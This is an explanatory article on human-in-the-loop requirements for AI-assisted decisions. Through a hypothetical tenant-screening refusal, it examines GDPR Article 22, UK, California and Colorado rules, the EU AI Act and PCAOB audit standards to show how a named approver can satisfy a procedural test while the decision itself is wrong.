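# Human-in-the-loop requirements for AI decisions: what they guarantee and what they fail to guarantee

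## What is a human-in-the-loop requirement?

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person must approve, make or review a decision that draws on the output of an AI system. The output can be a score, a ranking, a recommendation or a written rationale. Such rules appear in statutes, audit standards and company policies. They apply to many kinds of decisions, including those about welfare benefits, hiring, credit, medical treatment and housing.

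Human-in-the-loop requirements are common. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight in government alone. Canada's directive on automated decision-making requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases, and Washington State's facial recognition law calls for a reviewer with authority to change the decision. A paper on the European Corporate Governance Institute's website cites both as examples of an emerging pillar of AI regulation. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that the instruction to keep a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector policy.

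The phrase "human in the loop" comes from control engineering. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace it to early diagrams of remotely operated machines, in which information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the machine. A human operator can be part of that loop. A decision about credit or housing has no such loop, since the information comes from many places and the decision does not routinely flow back to them. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the phrase now mostly serves to reassure people and does not specify what the human does. Computer scientists use it even more broadly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also counts people who label data or give feedback to a system as humans in the loop.

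Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define a human in the loop as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". They call this definition problematic because people also shape a system long before any single decision, but it reflects how rule-makers tend to think. They also list nine roles that rule-makers might have in mind for this person, including correcting errors, justifying the decision and being accountable for it. A person can fill one of these roles well and another badly.

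### Approval, supervision and review on request

In the most familiar form of the requirement, a person must approve the system's recommendation before it takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the strongest and slowest kind of control, and warns that when the volume of outputs is high, it becomes rubber-stamping, or approving outputs without examining them.

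Under a supervision requirement, the system makes decisions by default while a person watches and can step in. The EDPS, the data protection supervisor for the European Union's own institutions, mainly has this arrangement in mind. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Supervision scales better than approval, and for some systems it is the only option. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that nobody can approve every step when an AI agent carries out a long task, and that the supervisor needs some signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. Many commercial agents do pause to ask for permission, but they ask their own user, who then also has to act as overseer.

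In the remaining form, a person reviews a case only if someone affected by the decision asks. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists accessible appeal mechanisms among the features of good oversight. Guidance from the US federal housing department in April 2024 recommended that landlords let rental applicants dispute negative information in a screening report. Review on request costs little because most people never ask. It also puts the burden on the person with the least information, who may not know that an automated system was involved.

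### Being necessary and being able to correct

These forms differ in when the person acts and, more basically, in what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose sorting human involvement by this second, causal difference.

Baum and Laux reserve "human in the loop" for a person whose contribution is required before any decision can be made. They call this role constitutive and compare the person to a gate. They use "human on the loop" for a person who can prevent, modify or override a decision that would otherwise be made without them. This role is corrective, and they compare the person to a switch. Laws and company policies use "human in the loop" loosely for both.

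An influential scale of automation that engineers published in 2000 distinguishes between requiring a human's approval and allowing a human veto. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. If the officer in charge is ill for a week, that week's decisions remain unsent at level 5 but all go out at level 6.

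A mandatory sign-off is a gate even when it has become routine, but the person signing may not be able to correct anything. An officer who must click "approve" on every case, and who lacks the time, information or standing to do otherwise, must take part in each decision but cannot improve any of them. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. The officer does not meet that definition. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate.

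One person often has to hold both roles. This creates a conflict, because someone whose job is to keep the process moving is poorly placed to criticise it. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation, or building the system so that it flags disagreements between the officer's judgment and an independent benchmark.

Within the corrective role, what a supervisor can fix depends on when they act. A supervisor who reviews an output before it takes effect can correct that decision, even if the output has been in a queue for a week. One who audits logs of past decisions can only improve future ones. Review on request doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the decision has usually taken effect already but the reviewer can still reverse it.

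The classification also depends on where one takes the process to start and end, as Baum and Laux acknowledge. An officer who signs refusal letters is necessary to the refusal but may have no part in producing the score behind it.

### A refused housing application

In a hypothetical case, a housing association lets a flat for $1,200 a month. One applicant earns $1,500 a month and has a housing voucher that covers $900 of the rent, so the applicant would pay $300. Under the association's rules, officers must refuse anyone who is unlikely to meet the obligations of the tenancy. A screening tool scores the applicant 38 out of 100 and recommends refusal, with the one-line rationale "income too low for the rent." A housing officer approves the refusal, and the association sends the letter.

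GAO's *Rental Housing* (2025), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that screening tools assemble credit, criminal, employment and eviction records. In this case the problem starts with those records, because the tool has picked up an eviction that belongs to another person with the same name. Of roughly 26,700 complaints about tenant screening that the federal consumer finance regulator received between January 2019 and September 2022, about 17,200 concerned inaccurate information. These figures don't give an error rate, since people with accurate reports have less reason to complain, but they suggest that inaccurate data is the first thing to check for.

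The model's developer built it to predict missed payments on debts of every kind, and its income test compares earnings with the full rent. The applicant fails this test because their income is 1.25 times the full rent, although it is 5 times the $300 they would actually pay. The model's result therefore reflects general creditworthiness, but the association's rules require a judgment about this tenancy.

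Two real applicants made a similar complaint against the screening company SafeRent, alleging that its score relied on credit history and debts unrelated to housing and failed to count vouchers as a reliable source of income. The parties settled in 2024, which left the allegation unproven. Fortune (2024) reported that the settlement requires a third party to validate any new SafeRent score. Validation means testing whether a system performs its intended task accurately enough on the cases it is used for. It would be the obvious way to catch a model that ignores vouchers, but a market report by the consumer finance regulator (CFPB, 2022) found that documented validation did not appear to be common in tenant risk modelling.

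The output then hides both faults. A score of 38 doesn't show which record lowered it, and the CFPB warned that bare scores and pass-or-fail recommendations can conceal data errors and magnify their effect. The written rationale makes this worse by mentioning only income. Most of the low score comes from the stranger's eviction, but nothing prompts Keller to check that record.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a person needs to oversee a system. The relevant information has to be available, and the person has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The person also needs the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention that is workable in the circumstances. Keller was poorly placed to catch the mistake. The screen shows the score and the rationale, but the voucher letter is in a different system, sixty files are waiting, and overriding the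 tool requires a manager's consent. The EDPS notes that even an officer with formal authority may hesitate, for fear of the consequences if the machine turns out to have been right. Gaube and colleagues describe the result as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

Suppose Keller finds the voucher letter but still approves the refusal because the score is so low. That would be automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. If Keller approved the refusal without opening the file, that would be rubber-stamping, but the log entry would be the same.

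It also matters that Keller did not write the reason for the refusal. In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling argues that officials with a duty to give reasons may not leave the writing to another person or a machine, because people discover by writing that a conclusion does not hold up. Dooling is writing about federal regulations, which are far more consequential than one tenancy. But an officer who had to explain the refusal from scratch would at least have had to work out what the applicant would pay each month.

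Finally, the association's file records Keller's name and role, the time, the score, the tool's version number and the rationale. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) points out that such a record can identify who signed without explaining the grounds the signer accepted. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that professionals write down their own estimate first, then see the model's output, then record what evidence they added and where their reasoning diverges from the model's. A file like this would show whether Keller had changed their mind after seeing the score. It would not show whether the change was an improvement, because, as the same paper says, judging that requires an independent criterion of quality.

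The applicant now asks for a review and sends payslips, because the letter cited income. A second officer compares them with the full rent and gets 1.25 again. The officer finds Keller's approval in order and upholds the refusal, though nobody has looked at the eviction.

### What the file establishes

An auditor who opens the file can settle some questions about this refusal and not others.

| Question | What the file holds | Does that settle it? |
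|---|---|---|
| Who approved the refusal? | Keller's name and login | Yes, unless staff share passwords |
| When? | A timestamp earlier than the letter | Yes |
| With what authority? | Keller's role, which carries power to approve | Yes for approving; overriding needed a manager |
| Were the data correct? | Only the score that came out of them | No; the court's eviction record would show the mix-up |
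| Did the tool answer the question in the rules? | A version number | No; one would need to know what the model predicts |
| Does the stated reason support the result? | One sentence about income | No; the voucher undercuts it |

The first three rows concern process, meaning whether the right person, with the proper authority, took the required steps in the required order. The others concern whether the analysis behind the output was sound, including its data, model, assumptions and reasoning. A decision can pass one test and fail the other. Keller's signature is valid, but the refusal is wrong. If Keller had lacked the authority to sign, the refusal would have been improper even if the analysis had been flawless.

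*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that even if an AI system could verify its own outputs perfectly, high-stakes work would still require someone to understand the content and accept responsibility for its use. On that view, a validated model still needs a named person to approve its decisions.

The two questions sometimes overlap. If the association's rules oblige officers to take vouchers into account, then ignoring one is a failure of process as well as a mistake of substance. Some definitions merge the two questions. The EDPS calls oversight meaningful when it improves the quality of the decisions, and by that measure nobody could tell from Keller's file whether the involvement was meaningful. Legal tests of meaningful human involvement vary in their wording, and it matters how much each one requires beyond a signature. The EDPS also warns against using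 oversight to compensate for a bad system. It says a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not go into production until its developers have dealt with the risks.

Confusing the two questions lets everyone involved blame someone else. SafeRent's lawyers argued that the company should not be liable for discrimination because landlords made the final decision. A landlord in Keller's position could reply that the score came from the company. Fortune reported that the judge declined to dismiss the claims based on SafeRent's argument.

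## What do laws accept as human involvement in a decision?

Laws differ in what they require of the person in the loop, depending on the legal effect of that person's involvement. Under European and Californian privacy rules, enough human involvement exempts a decision from the restrictions on automated decisions, which gives organisations a reason to claim it. The EU's AI Act makes human oversight mandatory for organisations. Once an organisation has looked at a score, Colorado's new rules presume that the score shaped the decision unless the organisation shows otherwise.

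### Involvement as a way out

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The standard example is an online lender that refuses an application with no person involved. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the individual, a law authorises it or the individual has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the individual obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

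Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if a person genuinely takes part in the decision, neither the article nor its safeguards apply. If a token reviewer were enough to avoid the article, an applicant could be worse off than with no reviewer, because nobody would have properly considered the case and the applicant would have lost the right to insist that somebody do so.

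Europe's data protection authorities tried to close this gap with joint guidelines, revised in 2018, that do not bind judges. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and an employee who routinely applies a machine-generated profile without any real influence on the result does not count as involved. The person reviewing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data.

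Uber deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. When the drivers argued that Article 22 applied, Uber replied that a specialist risk team had examined the cases. A lower court accepted that answer in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the team's role was little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the team's members had. In a ruling on the ride-hailing company Ola on the same day, the court also treated the calculation of fraud-probability scores as automated decision-making. Article 22 contains no presumption that a decision was automated, but a company that points to a human reviewer may well lose if it cannot describe what the reviewer knew or did.

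In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency, which knew how the score was calculated, would not owe the applicant an explanation under these rules, and the bank usually could not give one.

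The SCHUFA judgment makes it matter where a decision begins, and Baum and Laux's classification also depends on this. If the housing association were in the EU and refused nearly everyone with a score below 40, the screening company would have made an automated decision when it produced the score of 38, and Keller's later approval would not change that. The judgment gives no figure for "strongly", so a landlord that refuses 60% of low scorers cannot tell from it whether the scores it uses count as automated decisions.

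The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22C of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically in most circumstances, though tight limits remain on using sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

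The new articles also write the standard into the statute, defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The statute does not define "meaningful" further, but the UK regulator's guidance on AI, written under the earlier law, is more specific. It requires reviewers to check the recommendation actively, weigh and interpret it, consider all the input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in September 2026 that the mere presence of a human is not enough. This definition matters less in Britain than in the EU because a British organisation that fails the test can usually keep making automated decisions if it provides the safeguards.

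### California's test and the clinical exemption

California's privacy regulations set three conditions for human involvement in a decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. From 1 January 2027, the regulations apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without such involvement.

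The rules on automated decisions don't cover a business that meets all three conditions, however sophisticated its software. If a business fails any of them, even a spreadsheet can bring it under the rules if it replaces human judgment, according to the National Law Review. A covered business must give notice before it uses the technology, explain on request how the technology reached its output, and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

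Keller would fail this test because Keller lacks the authority to change the decision and doesn't analyze other relevant information. The regulations would therefore cover the association's tool, provided the underlying privacy law applies to the association. Many landlords fall outside that law, which covers only businesses that have at least roughly $28 million in annual revenue, process the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

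The association could fix the authority problem in an afternoon by changing its software settings. Making sure that officers analyse the files is much harder, because the regulations set no minimum time for the analysis. If an association trained its officers, gave them a button for changing the decision and circulated a policy telling them to read the whole file, it would have good paperwork for each condition even if nobody read the files.

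American medical law has an older exemption of this kind. Since a 2016 amendment to federal law, some software that gives recommendations to clinicians has not counted as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on the recommendation. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify.

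This condition requires the software to let the clinician review its reasoning, but the exemption does not depend on whether any clinician does so. The FDA's 2022 guidance, which the agency revised in 2026, recognised that the opportunity to review can have little practical value. It excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption because automation bias increases when a clinician has no time to consider other information.

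Because of the exemption from device regulation, the FDA does not examine evidence that the software is safe and effective before it reaches patients. The clinician's ability to check each recommendation replaces that outside review. This is reasonable if clinicians do check and are good at it.

### Involvement as a duty

Involving a person in a decision does not exempt anyone from the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable the overseer to stay aware of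 automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give those people the support they need. Keller's employer would also have trouble meeting the requirements for authority and support.

For most high-risk systems, the Act requires a supervisor who can step in, but nobody has to approve individual decisions. In Baum and Laux's terms, it usually requires a switch rather than a gate. The exception is systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum cases where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

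These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts. No one has yet had to comply with the AI Act's oversight rules for high-risk systems, so any claim about how well they work is a prediction.

Under California's SB 1120, only licensed clinicians may make an insurer's decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. A later law, SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, requires human involvement when employers use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer in California may therefore have to check whether a manager's involvement satisfies SB 947 even if that involvement is enough to take the software outside the privacy regulations.

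The two approaches give organisations different reasons to cheat. An organisation gains by overstating what its reviewers do if human involvement exempts its decisions from other obligations. When the law instead requires involvement, overstating it brings no such exemption, and the temptation is to do as little as possible.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in areas such as housing, employment, lending, education and public benefits. It covers technology that "materially influences" such a decision, which means that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. Tools used solely to summarise, translate or organise information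 for human review fall outside the law.

Colorado's threshold for coverage is much lower than California's. California's rules don't cover a business if a competent person with authority weighs the system's output alongside other relevant information. Colorado's law may still cover that business, because a score can influence a decision even when a person really makes it.

The statute allows the Attorney General to adopt presumptions about material influence. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions for comment. Both presumed material influence when the output pertained to the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, and the outcome was consistent with it. The versions differed in what an organisation could argue in response to the presumption.

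Under the first version, a factor was trivial only if its effect on the outcome was trifling or incidental. An organisation could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output, or had never seen it. The second version was less strict because a factor could count as trivial if other information played a significantly larger role. The organisation could look at the output first, as long as someone with authority and subject knowledge had independently reviewed substantial other information. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, judged that today's workflows would more easily satisfy the second version.

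A note written before the score appears is evidence that the score did not shape the judgment in it. A review done afterwards is much weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have read the rest of the file with the score in mind.

Colorado's Attorney General adopted rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the text as it applies to hiring. Under Rule 6.2, if an employer reviews a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person before or during the decision-making process, that output counts as a material influence unless the employer proves otherwise. Reviewing the output therefore brings a Colorado business within the state's rules, whereas in California it helps to take a business outside them.

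An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. That person should have carried out "an independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT is automated decision-making technology). They should also have had the authority, the expertise and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. Most of this resembles the less strict of the two August versions, but neither version mentioned time. Adding it is an improvement, because time is what busy reviewers most often lack, and employers buy these tools to save it.

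Rule 6.3 applies the test to a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score during the decision, but the manager can probably rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it. Saying that a human made the final call "is not, by itself, a rebuttal," according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, quoted by Staney.

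The adopted list also includes evidence that the employer made a decision that was not consistent with the output. Such a decision shows that a person did not just follow the recommendation, but it doesn't show that they considered it carefully or were right to reject it. A manager who carelessly reverses a correct recommendation also produces this evidence. An employer could even be tempted to encourage a few reversals to create such evidence.

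### Colorado's "meaningful human review"

If the presumption is rebutted, the law does not apply to the tool. For decisions the law does cover, people who suffer an adverse outcome have a right to ask for "meaningful human review", which the statute defines in unusual detail. The deployer must designate a reviewer who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained for the task, consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and not default to the system's output. They must also have enough information to understand what the output is for, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the main factors behind it. The developer does not have to reveal source code or trade secrets.

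According to Staney, the adopted rules add deadlines, giving an employer 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to complete it, and AI "may not assist" in the review. The ban on assistance prohibits an employer from having a second model check the first and a person sign what the second one wrote.

Colorado's definition is the most demanding in any of these laws, and it would have helped the refused housing applicant more than the actual review, in which the second officer looked only at income. Under this definition, the officer would have needed to know that an eviction record was among the main factors behind the score, and would have had reason to check the court's own record, the primary evidence for an eviction.

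But deployers must offer review only after someone asks, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute lets people seek correction of inaccurate personal data, but it does not require deployers to correct opinions, predictions or scores. Our applicant could therefore ask for the stranger's eviction to be removed but could not demand a better score than 38. Even a recalculated score would ignore the voucher.

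Disclosure may help the applicant as much as human review. The August draft in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required a deployer to explain the principal reasons for an adverse outcome accurately, and to disclose the score if it was one of them. A landlord that already owed the applicant a federal credit-reporting notice could have sent that notice instead, with some additions. Either way, the applicant could have asked which categories of data the tool used and received the name of every source, including individual courts. The applicant is the person most likely to recognise that an eviction record belongs to someone else, but had no reason to mention it when the refusal letter cited only income.

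### Are Colorado's rules in force?

Staney reports that, as of 3 December 2026, the Attorney General had adopted the rules but they were not yet final. The statute takes effect on 1 January 2027 regardless of the rules' status. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, and it creates no new right for individuals to sue. Until 2030, the Attorney General must generally give a violator 60 days to fix a curable problem before bringing an action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

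A federal court order currently blocks enforcement of Colorado's AI law. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's Attorney General jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines because the legislature seemed likely to change the law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) issued the order on 27 April, and it also covers any law that replaced the 2024 one in that legislative session. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) therefore treats the new statute as subject to the order.

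The order protects companies from investigation and penalties, even after enforcement begins, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to make that request. An employer that ignores the statute in early January would therefore break the law without penalty, unless the court rules very quickly.

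Business groups wanted a longer and firmer delay. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of the obligations. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) also objected to the Attorney General's statement that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", because the statement does not bind future enforcement decisions and gives companies nothing concrete to plan around. This complaint about vagueness is fair, and it applies to the people the law protects too, since a housing officer's habit of approving refusals unread is neither egregious on any one day nor clearly intentional.

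### Does any of this require the output to be correct?

The table compares what each law, or the official guidance on it, requires of the person.

| Law | Authority | Competence | Information | Time | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with regulators' guidelines | To change the decision | Enough to change the decision | All relevant data | Not specified | Actual influence on the result |
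| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22C, with regulator's guidance | To go against the recommendation | Enough to go against it | Input data and other relevant factors | Not specified | No routine application of the output |
| California privacy regulations | To make or change the decision | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | Not specified | Decision rests on the reviewer's own analysis |
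| US clinical software exemption | Not specified | A health professional | The basis for the recommendation | 2022 guidance excluded time-critical uses | No intention that the clinician rely primarily on the output |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | To disregard, override or stop | Competence and training | Capacities, limitations and means to interpret the output | Only "necessary support" | Awareness of automation bias |
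| Colorado, meaningful human review | To approve, modify or override | Training in the review | Primary evidence and main factors behind the output | A deadline, but no minimum | No defaulting to the output; no help from AI |
| Colorado, rebuttal of the presumption | To conduct an independent review | Subject expertise | Substantial information other than the output | Time reasonably necessary | Independent review, or a decision against the output |

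Almost all of these laws require reviewers to have authority and competence, but hardly any require that they have enough time. This is probably because an organisation can document authority and training once for its whole staff, whereas it has to find time for every case. The omission is unfortunate because a reviewer with full authority but only thirty seconds per case will mostly agree with the AI.

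None of the entries requires the approved output to be correct. Each describes the reviewer's position or conduct, and a well-placed reviewer who behaves properly can still reach the wrong answer. Suppose the association gives Keller an hour for the file, training on the tool and full power to override it. Keller reads the payslips, finds the voucher letter and decides that $300 a month is affordable. The eviction was somebody else's, but the record carries the applicant's name, so Keller accepts it and refuses the application on that ground. Keller's review would very likely satisfy California's test, and the association could probably rebut Colorado's presumption.

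A few provisions come closer to the substance of the decision. Colorado's requirement to consider primary evidence would push a reviewer towards the court record, if "available" extends to records that the association does not already hold. Under one of the August proposals, it was relevant whether the outcome was consistent with the other information the decision-maker had reviewed. The AI Act's rule on biometric matches goes furthest, because two people must confirm the output itself. But if both make the same mistake about a blurred photograph, the deployer has still complied.

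Legislators would find it hard to write a law that accepted human involvement only when the decision turned out to be right. Organisations could not know in advance whether they had complied, and for predictions such as future rent arrears, the right answer may never be known. Legislators can regulate what a reviewer has and does, and deal with correctness in separate provisions. The AI Act has separate articles on data quality and accuracy, which bind the provider whether or not anyone oversees the system. English public law separately requires officials to make reasonable inquiries before deciding, under the Tameside duty.

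Under an exception in California's regulations, as Zweifel-Keegan describes it, a business need not offer an opt-out or a human appeal when it uses a tool solely to assess someone's ability to perform for an admission or hiring decision, if it can show that the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Colorado's statute, by contrast, provides that compliance with its requirements is no defence to a breach of any other law, so an association that gave the applicant a flawless human review could still face a discrimination claim over how its tool treats vouchers.

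## Why does a named approver satisfy an auditor?

Auditors usually test an organisation's controls, the routines that prevent mistakes or catch them in time, because this takes less work than rechecking every decision. The housing association's rule that an officer must approve every refusal is a control, and so is a company's rule that a finance manager must review each branch's accounts every month. If the auditor can show that a control works, they can rely on it and recheck far fewer decisions.

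The most detailed rules for this work come from financial reporting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Those firms follow the PCAOB's *AS 2201* when they test a company's controls over its accounts. An auditor of housing decisions doesn't have to follow that standard, but also needs to work out what a signature proves.

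### How an auditor tests a control

The auditor starts with a description of the control: who does what, when, and with which information. A walkthrough helps check that description. The auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff, and questions the staff along the way. The auditor then collects evidence that the control ran throughout the period, usually by examining a sample of the times it should have run.

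Suppose the auditor picks 25 of the association's refusals at random and finds that each has an officer's name and an approval time earlier than the letter's. If officers had skipped the approval in 10% of cases, a sample of 25 would include no skipped approvals only about 7% of the time. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that officers skip it in fewer than 10% of cases.

The name, the time and the approval are nearly ideal evidence for this test. The software records them for every case with almost no effort, so nobody has to rely on an officer's memory. An auditor who knows nothing about tenancies can see whether an approval was recorded. The name also lets the auditor check that the approver held the right role and did not prepare the file they approved.

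However, the sample only measures how often approvals are missing. If 4% of the recommended refusals are wrong and the officers approve every one of them, all 25 files will pass. Even an auditor who redid the 25 decisions would have a 36% chance of drawing no wrong refusals, and would then learn nothing about whether officers catch them. Planting known errors in the queue would avoid that problem.

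### Could the control have caught the error?

An auditor can separately find that a control exists, that it operated, and that it was precise enough to catch the errors it is meant for. The association's written policy and the "approve" button show that the control exists. The 25 approvals show that officers carried out the step. None of this evidence shows that an officer who followed the policy would have noticed that an eviction in the applicant's record belonged to someone else.

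AS 2201 sets out two tests for a control. The test of design effectiveness is whether the control could prevent or detect a material error if people with the necessary authority and competence carry it out as prescribed. This test also covers the control's precision. The test of operating effectiveness is whether the control is working as designed and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence.

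Keller's review fails the design test because the screen shows only the score and the rationale. An officer could follow the policy all year and never see an eviction record. The review also does poorly on the operating test, because Keller needs a manager's consent to override the tool. An auditor who checked only the 25 approvals would miss both faults.

The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) lists several factors that affect a review's precision. A review of revenue by location or product line is normally more precise than a review of the company's total revenue. A reviewer who compares figures with an expectation needs one precise enough to reveal a serious error. The threshold for investigating a difference also matters. If an error of $1 million would matter to investors, and a company with four branches investigates only differences above $400,000, each branch could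 have an uninvestigated error of $390,000, for a total of $1.56 million.

These factors apply to AI outputs too. A manager who looks at the monthly number of refusals reviews the decisions much less precisely than one who opens the files. An officer who sees the score before forming a view of the applicant has no expectation to compare it with.

### How little a sign-off proves

The PCAOB's staff wrote the 2013 alert because inspectors kept finding poor audits of internal controls. Companies rely heavily on management reviews, in which a manager compares recorded figures with expected ones and investigates large differences. The staff said that checking that someone signed off on such a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the control is effective.

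The alert gives an example of what an auditor should do instead. A company has four branches, and each month the branch controllers compare their branches' expenses with last year's figures and the forecast. They investigate differences above a threshold set by the chief financial officer and discuss the results with that officer. The auditor asks whether the forecasts are a sensible basis for comparison, whether the threshold is low enough and whether the controllers are competent. For selected months, the auditor gets the information a controller used, redoes the analysis and compares the results. The auditor also observes some of the meetings, or reads summaries of them, and checks whether anyone took the corrective action needed.

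AS 2201 ranks ways of testing a control by how much evidence they normally produce. From least to most, they are asking staff about the control, watching them perform it, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to show that a control is effective. A signed approval ranks fairly high because it is a document, but it records only that someone signed. An auditor would learn much more from it if it also recorded what the reviewer compared, what looked wrong and what they did about it.

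When a reviewer relies on a computer-generated report, the alert requires auditors to test both the review and the controls over the report's accuracy and completeness. Inspectors had found firms that tested the review but assumed the report was reliable. By this logic, an auditor could not accept Keller's approval as a working control without examining where the score came from.

The standard also bars auditors from inferring that a control works because the accounts are correct. A company can have a serious weakness in its controls even if its accounts contain no material error. Likewise, an association can have a bad review process even if it happened to refuse only unsuitable applicants this year.

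Many auditors did not meet these rules. Inspectors examined 309 audits in their 2010 round and found that in 46 (15%), the audit firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's controls. They found less serious faults in another 16%. In 39 of the 46, the firm also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts, partly because auditors who trust a control check the figures it covers less thoroughly.

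The alert is staff guidance and creates no rules, but the standard behind it has changed little. Amendments to AS 2201 that take effect on 15 December 2026 alter a paragraph on planning and add a new paragraph at the end, but do not change the tests of controls. The problem has also persisted. The PCAOB's *Root Cause Analysis* (2024) uses insufficient testing of management review controls as an example of an audit deficiency.

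Inspection results for the four largest audit firms improved sharply between 2024 and 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the overall improvement at 1 in 14,000. Auditors may have got better, or the inspectors may have changed their methods or become more lenient. The lower deficiency count doesn't show which of these happened, just as a full set of approvals doesn't show whether the officers who gave them were careful.

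A named approver satisfies an auditor who is checking whether a step took place. The PCAOB expects more of an auditor checking whether the step works, but that additional work takes hours of skilled labour for each control, whereas the approval log already exists.

### Making one person answerable

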